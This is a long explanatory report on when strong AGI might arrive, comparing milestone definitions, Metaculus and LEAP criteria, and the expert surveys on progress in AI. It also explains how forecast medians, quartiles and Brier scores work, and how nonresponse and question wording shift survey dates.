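# When will strong AGI arrive? Forecasts for 2035 to 2040, expert surveys and forecasting track records

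## What counts as strong AGI or high-level machine intelligence, and how to read a forecast date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do, unlike narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001.

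Some forecasters now expect AI that can do all or nearly all human work around 2035 to 2040. A large survey of AI researchers gives later dates, and the forecasting site Metaculus gives an earlier one. These dates are for different events. One is when a single system passes four tests, including assembling a model car. Another is when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. This report uses "strong AGI" to mean a single AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all work, and it keeps each forecast's original name and criteria.

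Under a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to the AGI era after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which ran one of the tests behind the excitement, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but its definition starts with systems that work in one domain under close supervision, which is far short of doing all human work.

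### The survey milestones: HLMI and FAOL

The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reproduces the wording respondents saw, which defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without a major disruption.

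The word "every" includes physical work, so HLMI has not arrived if people still do even one task better or at lower cost, whether that is nursing a patient or wiring an old house. A robot that wires the house perfectly at three times an electrician's wage does not meet the condition. The date does not depend on whether anyone buys the robot, so slow customers, licensing rules and unions do not affect it. The word "machines" is plural, so a thousand specialised systems could meet the definition as well as one general system.

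The survey's second milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL). It arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Like the first milestone, it is defined by feasibility.

Since occupations consist of tasks, HLMI should imply full automation of labor (FAOL), or nearly so. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave FAOL a 50% chance was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The preprint of the same study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), suggests that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may forecast adoption when asked about feasibility. If the first explanation is right, the HLMI date partly reflects when respondents expect machines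 to do desk work, even though the definition covers all tasks.

The meaning of HLMI also varies outside the survey. In 2025, a group of 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, gave dates for HLMI along with other predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* defines their milestone in nearly the same words as ESPAI, including the requirement to do every task and the cost condition. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That definition doesn't require robots or include a cost condition, so it could be met years sooner.

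### The Metaculus questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts on questions with written resolution criteria, the rules that decide when and how a question closes. The two relevant questions, both written by users, are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020).

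To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must do four things. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. It must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in a set of test sentences, reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone actively works against the machine.

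The question on "general" AI has harder conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces in full for a betting market on the same event:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio. The test is adversarial: judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and to unmask the computer.
- Given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
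- It averages at least 90% on a large question-and-answer benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer to each.

By late 2026 AI has clearly met one of these conditions and probably a second. OpenAI reported an average above 90% on MMLU for its o1 model in September 2024. There seems to be no recent published APPS score at the required level, since developers have moved on to harder tests. But the interview problems in APPS are short, and by May 2026 an Anthropic model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, so the best models would probably meet this condition too.

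The Turing test and the model car test seem unresolved. No developer appears to have shown a pass under the two-hour Turing test rules, and the model car test has the least evidence of all the tests. Before Astra's release, Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI systems could not make a sandwich or reliably pilot a drone.

Both questions were still open in a Metaculus listing from after mid-May 2026. To close the "general" question, one "unified" system must meet all four conditions, so a language model from one company and a robot from another would not count together. The question can close through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. The developer statement is a fairly easy route. If Brockman had credibly said that Astra met the four conditions, the question could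 have closed on that basis, but his remark was about AGI at large.

The criteria have changed too. The older text also required at least 75% on every MMLU subject, but a February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* no longer includes that minimum. A Metaculus forecast from 2026 therefore has a slightly easier target than one from 2021.

A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do ordinary work such as running a payroll department. The tests only sample general ability, and a developer could in principle train one network on just those four without breaking the "unified" rule. The Turing test gives the best evidence of general ability among them, because two hours of hostile questioning would be hard for a narrowly trained system to pass.

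### LEAP's AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

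LEAP's definition compares the system with how professionals performed in 2025, so people who get better with AI tools do not raise the bar. The 90% threshold applies to each occupation separately, so a system that beats excellent accountants on 95% of their tasks but excellent lawyers on 85% of theirs does not qualify. The cost condition is much looser than HLMI's. Panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's own panel will agree that such a system exists, which adds time for the panel to recognize it and leaves some room for subjective judgment. A footnote in the same post defines the system differently, as one that beats "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, and it is hard to know which version each panelist had in mind.

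Astra probably does not meet this standard. 吴 reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one that resembles real office processes. These are pass rates, without a 90th-percentile professional for comparison. But a system that scores 41.4% on the office test is far from one that could win on nine tasks in ten in every office occupation.

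### Definitions that researchers have proposed

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that economic value doesn't capture all of intelligence, and that the definition seems to require deployment, which law or custom can delay for years after the technology works.

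Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of non-physical tasks. "Emerging AGI" equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert AGI" at least the 90th. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. They placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level in 2023, and their September 2025 revision still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". They think OpenAI's threshold corresponds to a level above Expert.

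*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, using tasks adapted from tests for people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

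Because the total score is a plain average, high scores on other abilities make up for that zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts and then takes a root. GPT-4 scored 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0 on the five parts of general knowledge, which gives an ordinary average of 80 but a geometric mean of 6.3. The geometric mean would be exactly 0 if the calculation didn't replace the zero with a tiny positive number. A person who could not form new memories could not hold most jobs, so the harsher calculation seems closer to what strong AGI requires. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score is about human-level minds and does not directly predict automation.

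Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published a plan in March 2026 to assess AI on their own list of ten faculties, but it does not yet include scores for any model. They would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For professional work, that is a lower bar than a comparison with skilled adults, because a system can know more law than 99% of that sample and still know less than an average lawyer.

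They also argue for testing a whole system, including its tools, because developers increasingly ship models that way. This choice can greatly affect results. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Any definition that refers to "a system" therefore has to specify which surrounding software is included.

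### The milestones side by side

The table runs roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | Physical work? | Cost condition | One system or many | Feasibility or deployment | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | No | None | One | Public demonstration or announcement | Metaculus, developers or a small committee |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Yes, one assembly task | None | One | Public demonstration or announcement | Metaculus, developers or a small committee |
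| 100% on the ten-ability AGI score | No | None | One | Ability in tests | Anyone who runs the tests |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | No | None | One | Ability, not deployment | Nobody yet; standard tests do not exist |
| LEAP's AGI | No | At most 5 times human cost | One | On sale | More than half of LEAP's panel |
| FAOL | Yes | Cheaper than humans | Many allowed | Feasibility | Nobody; respondents imagine it |
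| HLMI | Yes | Cheaper than humans | Many allowed | Feasibility | Nobody; respondents imagine it |

Only part of this order follows from the definitions. A system that beats the 90th-percentile professional nearly everywhere also beats the median one, so LEAP's AGI should come no earlier than Competent AGI, except perhaps for tasks with no economic use. HLMI implies FAOL. Both demand more than LEAP's AGI in physical work and cost, but either could be achieved by many separate machines, with no single system that LEAP would count. Metaculus's "general" AI fits the order poorly because it needs a robot, which LEAP's AGI does not, but otherwise demands far less. The ten-ability score's place in the order is a guess.

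Strong AGI falls between LEAP's AGI and HLMI. It is a single system that can do nearly all work, including a good deal of physical work, but it doesn't have to outperform people at every task. No source in the table forecasts exactly this milestone, so any date for strong AGI is partly inferred from forecasts of similar ones.

### Reading a forecast date

A forecast of "2040" is nearly always a median date, meaning the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened by then. The median can differ from the year the forecaster considers most likely, and it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is.

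A full forecast is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then, so it never falls. For example, suppose two forecasters, Flat and Bell, make forecasts at the start of 2027 with the same median, the end of 2040, but different curves. Flat thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that begins without it, about 4.8%. Bell thinks a known series of steps remains, and uses a bell curve for the arrival date, centred on the end of 2040 with a standard deviation of four years.

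| AGI by the end of | Flat | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9% | under 1% |
| 2032 | 26% | 2% |
| 2036 | 39% | 16% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 61% | 89% |
| 2054 | 75% | over 99% |

Both forecasts have a median of 2040 and would be reported as "2040". But Flat's forecast also implies a more than 25% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2032, and a 25% chance that it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2054. Most published AGI forecasts look more like Flat's, with a long tail of later dates, and for these a median of 2040 is no reason to assume that AGI won't arrive by 2032.

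The 25% to 75% range summarizes this. It runs from the date by which the forecaster gives a 25% chance of arrival to the date by which they give a 75% chance, also called the lower and upper quartiles. Half the probability lies outside this range. Flat's range is late 2032 to the end of 2054, and Bell's is spring 2038 to autumn 2043. The Metaculus listing uses the same format. For "general" AI, it showed a median of November 2030, with March 2028 and October 2036 in brackets.

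If a forecast's 25% date passes and the event hasn't happened, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see this three times in four. For example, an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a 25% date of November 2025, and the question was still open in 2026. A forecaster's median can also keep moving later just because AGI hasn't arrived, without any change in their underlying views. If 2032 ends without AGI, Flat's median moves to the end of 2046, still fourteen years ahead, while Bell's moves by a few weeks.

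A group's median date depends on how its members' forecasts are combined. Some sources take the middle answer, so if five people's median dates are 2030, 2033, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the group's median is 2040. ESPAI instead fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If one person gives an 80% chance by 2040 and another gives 20%, the average is 50%, so the aggregate median date is 2040 even though neither person's own median is 2040.

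Ranges around group forecasts also differ in meaning. The 25% to 75% bars in the preprint by Grace and colleagues show uncertainty within the averaged forecast. The shaded band in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* covers the middle half of individual respondents' curves, so it shows how much people disagree. The 95% confidence band in the ESPAI charts narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, although they agreed no more than before.

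Some forecast dates are conditional. LEAP's panelists first give the probability that AGI arrives before 2100, and then the year, assuming it does. The median expert put that probability at 80%, so the chance that AGI arrives by the median year is roughly 40%, half of 80%. The year by which the overall chance reaches 50% is later.

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score once the outcome is known. The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. Some authors add up the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.

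On "AGI by the end of 2032", Flat's 26% would score 0.07 if it does not happen and 0.55 if it does. Bell's 2% would score almost 0 if it does not happen and 0.96 if it does. Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. If the real chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% will average 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.20 for saying 0%.

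A score on one question is weak evidence of forecasting skill. If 2032 passes without AGI, Bell scores better than Flat, even if Flat's probabilities were exactly right. A track record takes dozens of questions, and the arrival of AGI is only one, so existing track records are based on smaller events that resolve sooner.

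## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the largest source of AGI timeline forecasts from AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. Her team tries to contact every researcher who has recently published at certain leading AI venues. These researchers know the technology and how it has developed, but, as Grace and colleagues point out, they may have no particular skill at forecasting.

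| Survey | Who was invited | Answers | Response rate | HLMI, 10% chance by | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

All these dates come from averaging the respondents' probability curves. The 2024 survey is missing from the table because AI Impacts' announcement of the results gives no date for either milestone.

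### The four ESPAI surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. On average, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. They gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122.

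Six years later the team invited about 4,300 authors from the same two conferences to take part in a new survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave the median date for HLMI as 2059, which small corrections to the code and data later changed to 2060. The date had hardly moved, so the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, whereas critics of AI forecasting sometimes complain that human-level AI always stays the same number of years away. A stable date is what one would expect from people who had seen roughly the progress they expected.

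The 2023 survey was much bigger. That October, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or the journal JMLR. To keep the survey short, each person got a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL. The median date for HLMI came forward by 13 years, to 2047. The median for FAOL came forward by 48 years, to 2116, with a 10% chance by 2037.

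The middle of the forecast moved earlier between 2016 and 2023, but respondents did not become more confident that HLMI would arrive in the 2020s. The 2016 respondents gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and the 2023 respondents gave it the same chance by 2027. The later date was partly unavoidable, because by late 2023 the year 2025 was very close and HLMI was plainly some way off.

### Why the HLMI date moved 13 years in 2023

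The difference between the two surveys is more likely to come from researchers changing their minds than from the 2023 survey reaching different people. The surveys were fourteen months apart, and in that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots. Four of the six venues in the 2023 survey were new, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect of this on opinion.

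However, forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the date by which respondents gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible moved only one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Respondents already expected most of these tasks to be feasible within ten years, so the dates had less room to move than a date in 2060. Still, a one-year change in the task dates does not easily explain a 13-year change in the HLMI date. Respondents seem to have revised their general impression of how fast AI was progressing, and their HLMI date probably reflects that impression more than a list of what remains to be done.

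The answers about the hardest tasks support the same conclusion. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. That is three years after their date for HLMI, which by definition includes every task that human workers do. Only about 250 people answered about each task, and a partly different group answered about HLMI, so chance could explain the three-year gap. But anyone who worked out an HLMI date from the hardest tasks would put it after all of them.

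The FAOL date moves even more easily. It moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The averaged FAOL curve is flat, rising from 10% in 2037 to 50% only in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If respondents raised their probabilities by five percentage points across the board, the median FAOL date would move a decade or more earlier, compared with about three years for HLMI. The swings in the FAOL date therefore make the changes in opinion look larger than they were.

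### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts released the results of the 2024 survey in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title also includes "sooner than we thought", which suggests that at least some forecast dates moved earlier again, but it is not clear from the announcement which ones moved or by how much. The HLMI and FAOL dates should be in the full results, which are in a separate document.

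In the survey's most widely circulated result, respondents expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which dates the survey to December 2024. The 2054 estimate is slightly later than the 2023 answer, so the 2024 respondents did not expect everything sooner. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

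The survey's response rate probably fell sharply in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions tens of thousands of people who did not take part in that round. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,580 answers represent a response rate of about 7% or less, half the rate of the year before.

Because the 2024 results came out so late, the 2023 figures remained standard for more than two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of the field, still cited 2047 as the newest date from a large expert survey. The 2047 date reflects opinions from October 2023, before the first AI models trained to reason at length.

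### Other surveys of researchers

Three other teams asked AI researchers for dates between 2017 and 2019, and their results are close to those of the early ESPAI rounds.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, surveyed about 300 experts in AI and robotics and about 550 members of the public for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the public. Walsh's milestone is easier to reach than HLMI because machines need only match a typical person in most professions, yet his AI experts' median was the same as that of ESPAI's respondents in 2016. This is another sign that researchers' answers depended little on the exact definition.

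Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They asked what share of paid human tasks AI would be able to perform. The median forecasts were a 50% chance that AI could perform 90% of these tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068). On these forecasts, strong AGI would arrive between the two dates. The 25-year gap shows how much the forecast date depends on whether the last few tasks are included.

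Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in late 2019 and published it in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do every or almost every task that people can do now. The survey is not fully independent of ESPAI, because the team again invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML and recontacted some of the 2016 respondents. It does show that the 2060 date stayed stable between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys, rather than moving away and back.

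In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of the 475 researchers who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). A researcher can believe that AGI needs a new idea and also expect someone to have that idea by 2032, so the result doesn't show that AGI is far away, although people often cite it as evidence that it is. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since the survey, because developers have kept adding new methods to their models. The result is evidence against a forecast that gets its date purely by extending trends in computing power, if the forecast assumes that no new methods will be necessary.

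### How widely researchers disagree

The averaged curves don't show how widely individual forecasts vary. In its summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts notes that individuals "disagreed a lot", and in the charts of individual forecasts some curves rise almost at once while others stay low for decades.

In the 2023 survey, the average probability of HLMI by 2027 was 10%. At most a fifth of respondents can have given it 50% or more by that year, because otherwise the average would be higher. By the same reasoning, at most a fifth can have thought FAOL more likely than not by 2037, so only a small minority expected machines to be capable of every occupation by the mid-2030s.

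Some of the disagreement is geographic. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. The difference was smaller in 2023, when people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else. It isn't clear why the groups differ, but differences in technical knowledge are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences.

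Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would speed up its own development explosively. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, academics will increasingly base their forecasts on older models than company researchers do.

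This matters for ESPAI because it invites people based on their publications. Frontier companies publish less than they used to, so the survey probably underrepresents the people closest to the newest systems. Those people may know more, but they also have money and reputation invested in rapid progress. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure how much the groups differ.

Respondents also disagreed about which jobs would be automated last. Asked in the 2023 survey to name one of the last occupations that machines would master, they most often chose work in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. AI researchers thus most often named work like their own. They may be right that research is especially hard to automate, but people in most professions know the difficulties of their own job better than those of other jobs.

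Some respondents did not realise how much their forecasts differed. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. Many of the 44% could be right, since many people must be near the middle of even a very wide range.

AI Impacts accepts in its *FAQ* that the answers vary so widely that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined judgment could still be good. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as underestimating how quickly a new method will improve.

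### Are the people who answer typical?

In 2023, 85% of the researchers invited to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not respond. A reader commenting on the paper argued that this makes the results doubtful. Researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently.

That comment was about the risks of AI, but a similar argument applies to dates. Someone who thinks AGI is close has more reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it than someone who thinks the subject is silly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed people at three conferences. Those at the conference specifically about human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences.

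AI Impacts replies that the response rate is normal for a survey of this type. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be expected to get only about 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got about 4,250 answers, a response rate of 4%. ESPAI is therefore no worse than comparable surveys on this measure, but they could all have the same problem.

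The better replies to the concern about response bias draw on how people were recruited and how many finished the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and the team sent several reminders and paid about 2,000 respondents $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so hardly anyone left because they disliked the questions. About 15% of the people who looked at the survey left without answering anything, which could have introduced a little bias. Most of the possible bias must come from the people who ignored the email.

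Those people might have recognised the senders, who have ties to groups that worry about AI. In 2022, Grace varied the affiliations and logos in the invitations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8 to 9% before the reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since the aim was to get more answers, but a strong effect would probably have been visible.

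AI Impacts also compared respondents by how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as respondents overall. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the risk figure. It is weaker evidence about the date forecasts, because people who agree on how dangerous a technology is can still disagree about when it will arrive.

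The most direct evidence on whether nonresponse skewed the forecast dates concerns where researchers studied. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. The difference would be only about one year even if half the invitees had studied in Asia.

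Enthusiasts' own answers could not have moved the date much either. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If this group gave HLMI an average chance of 70% by 2047, compared with 50% for all respondents, removing their answers would lower the overall chance to about 48% and make the median date one or two years later.

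The views of the people who did not answer are harder to account for because there are so many of them. If they would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047, ten points lower than those who answered, the figure for everyone invited would be 41.5% and the median date would move to about 2052. A ten-point gap would be large for a survey with such a vague invitation, yet it would change the date by only about five years, while asking about occupations instead of tasks changes it by about 70.

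AI Impacts acknowledges that some people avoid the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 it asked non-respondents why they had declined, and only twelve answered. Two of them said they had declined partly to prevent harm they expected from such research. The 2024 response rate was probably much lower, and most of the tests described here used the 2023 data, so the newer results need separate checks.

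### What the 2023 survey implies for 2035 to 2040

The 2023 survey's two headline figures for HLMI are 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. There are two simple ways to estimate the probabilities for 2035 to 2040 from these figures. A straight line between the two points adds two percentage points a year. The other method assumes the same chance of arrival in each year that begins without HLMI, which works out at 2.9%. The two methods give nearly identical answers for FAOL, so the table has only one column for it.

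| Arrival by | HLMI, straight line | HLMI, constant yearly chance | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 26% | 29% | 9% |
| 2036 | 28% | 31% | 9% |
| 2037 | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 2038 | 32% | 35% | 11% |
| 2039 | 34% | 37% | 11% |
| 2040 | 36% | 39% | 12% |

These estimates could differ from the survey's actual curve by a few points. They imply about a 25% chance that HLMI arrives before 2035, about 12% that it arrives from 2035 to 2040, and a little over 60% that it arrives later or never. Someone whose median date for HLMI falls between 2035 and 2040 therefore expects it sooner than the average respondent did in 2023. The difference is moderate, since the survey's probability of HLMI by that person's median date is 26% to 39%, compared with the person's own 50%.

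For full automation of labor (FAOL), a 50% chance by 2040 would be about four times the survey's figure. Anyone who uses the survey to judge a date for strong AGI has to decide which of the two questions the respondents understood better.

Strong AGI is also easier to achieve than HLMI, so the 2023 respondents would probably have given it a higher chance by 2040 than the 36% to 39% in the table. We can only guess how much higher, but the difference could be large, because Gruetzemacher's respondents predicted a 25-year gap between AI that can do 90% of tasks and AI that can do 99%.

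If 2027 ends without HLMI, however, the survey's forecast moves later. Removing the 10% probability it gave to HLMI by then and rescaling the rest lowers the chance of HLMI by 2035 to about 20% and by 2040 to about 30%, and moves the median date to around 2050. This calculation assumes that respondents have learned nothing since October 2023 except that HLMI hasn't arrived. They have seen three years of rapid progress, so their current median date is probably earlier than 2047.

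## How wording and calculation move the survey dates

The best-known result of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, depends on how the team asked the question and how it combined the answers. Katja Grace's team randomly assigned each respondent one version of a question, which makes the effect of wording easy to measure. The groups who got different versions should hold the same opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance, the question must be the cause. The team found in early rounds that answers depended on the version, and AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it has kept all the versions since then for this reason.

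### Tasks or occupations

The survey's HLMI question is about tasks, while its question on full automation of labor (FAOL) is about occupations. The forecast date for FAOL was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

The gap already appears in the raw answers, which AI Impacts has published. People who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. People who were asked for a probability gave a median answer of 50% for HLMI within 40 years, but only 10% for FAOL within 50 years.

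Taken literally, the dates describe a very strange future in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations while some occupations still cannot be automated, as the blog post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* points out. No respondent predicted this, because nobody answered both questions. But since respondents were assigned a question at random, most people in the HLMI group would probably have given a much later date if they had been asked the other one.

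Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the sets of questions, besides the possibility that the word "occupations" makes people picture physical work or forecast adoption. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the automation of four specific jobs, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and date that too.

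The answers about specific jobs help to test these explanations. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, break down the 2016 answers by where respondents had studied:

| Years from 2016 until a 50% chance of automation | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
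| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Physical work may add a little to the gap but is unlikely to be the main cause. Respondents put AI research, which is almost entirely desk work, decades after surgery. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, seven years before their date for HLMI.

The adoption explanation also does not fit the late date for AI researchers. Regulators, insurers and unions can hold up driverless trucks and robot surgeons for years, while an AI company can automate its own research as soon as the software is good enough. If respondents were forecasting adoption, they should have given AI research an early date. The blog post also suggests that some may have been thinking of jobs that society would never let machines do, but that would not explain the late date either.

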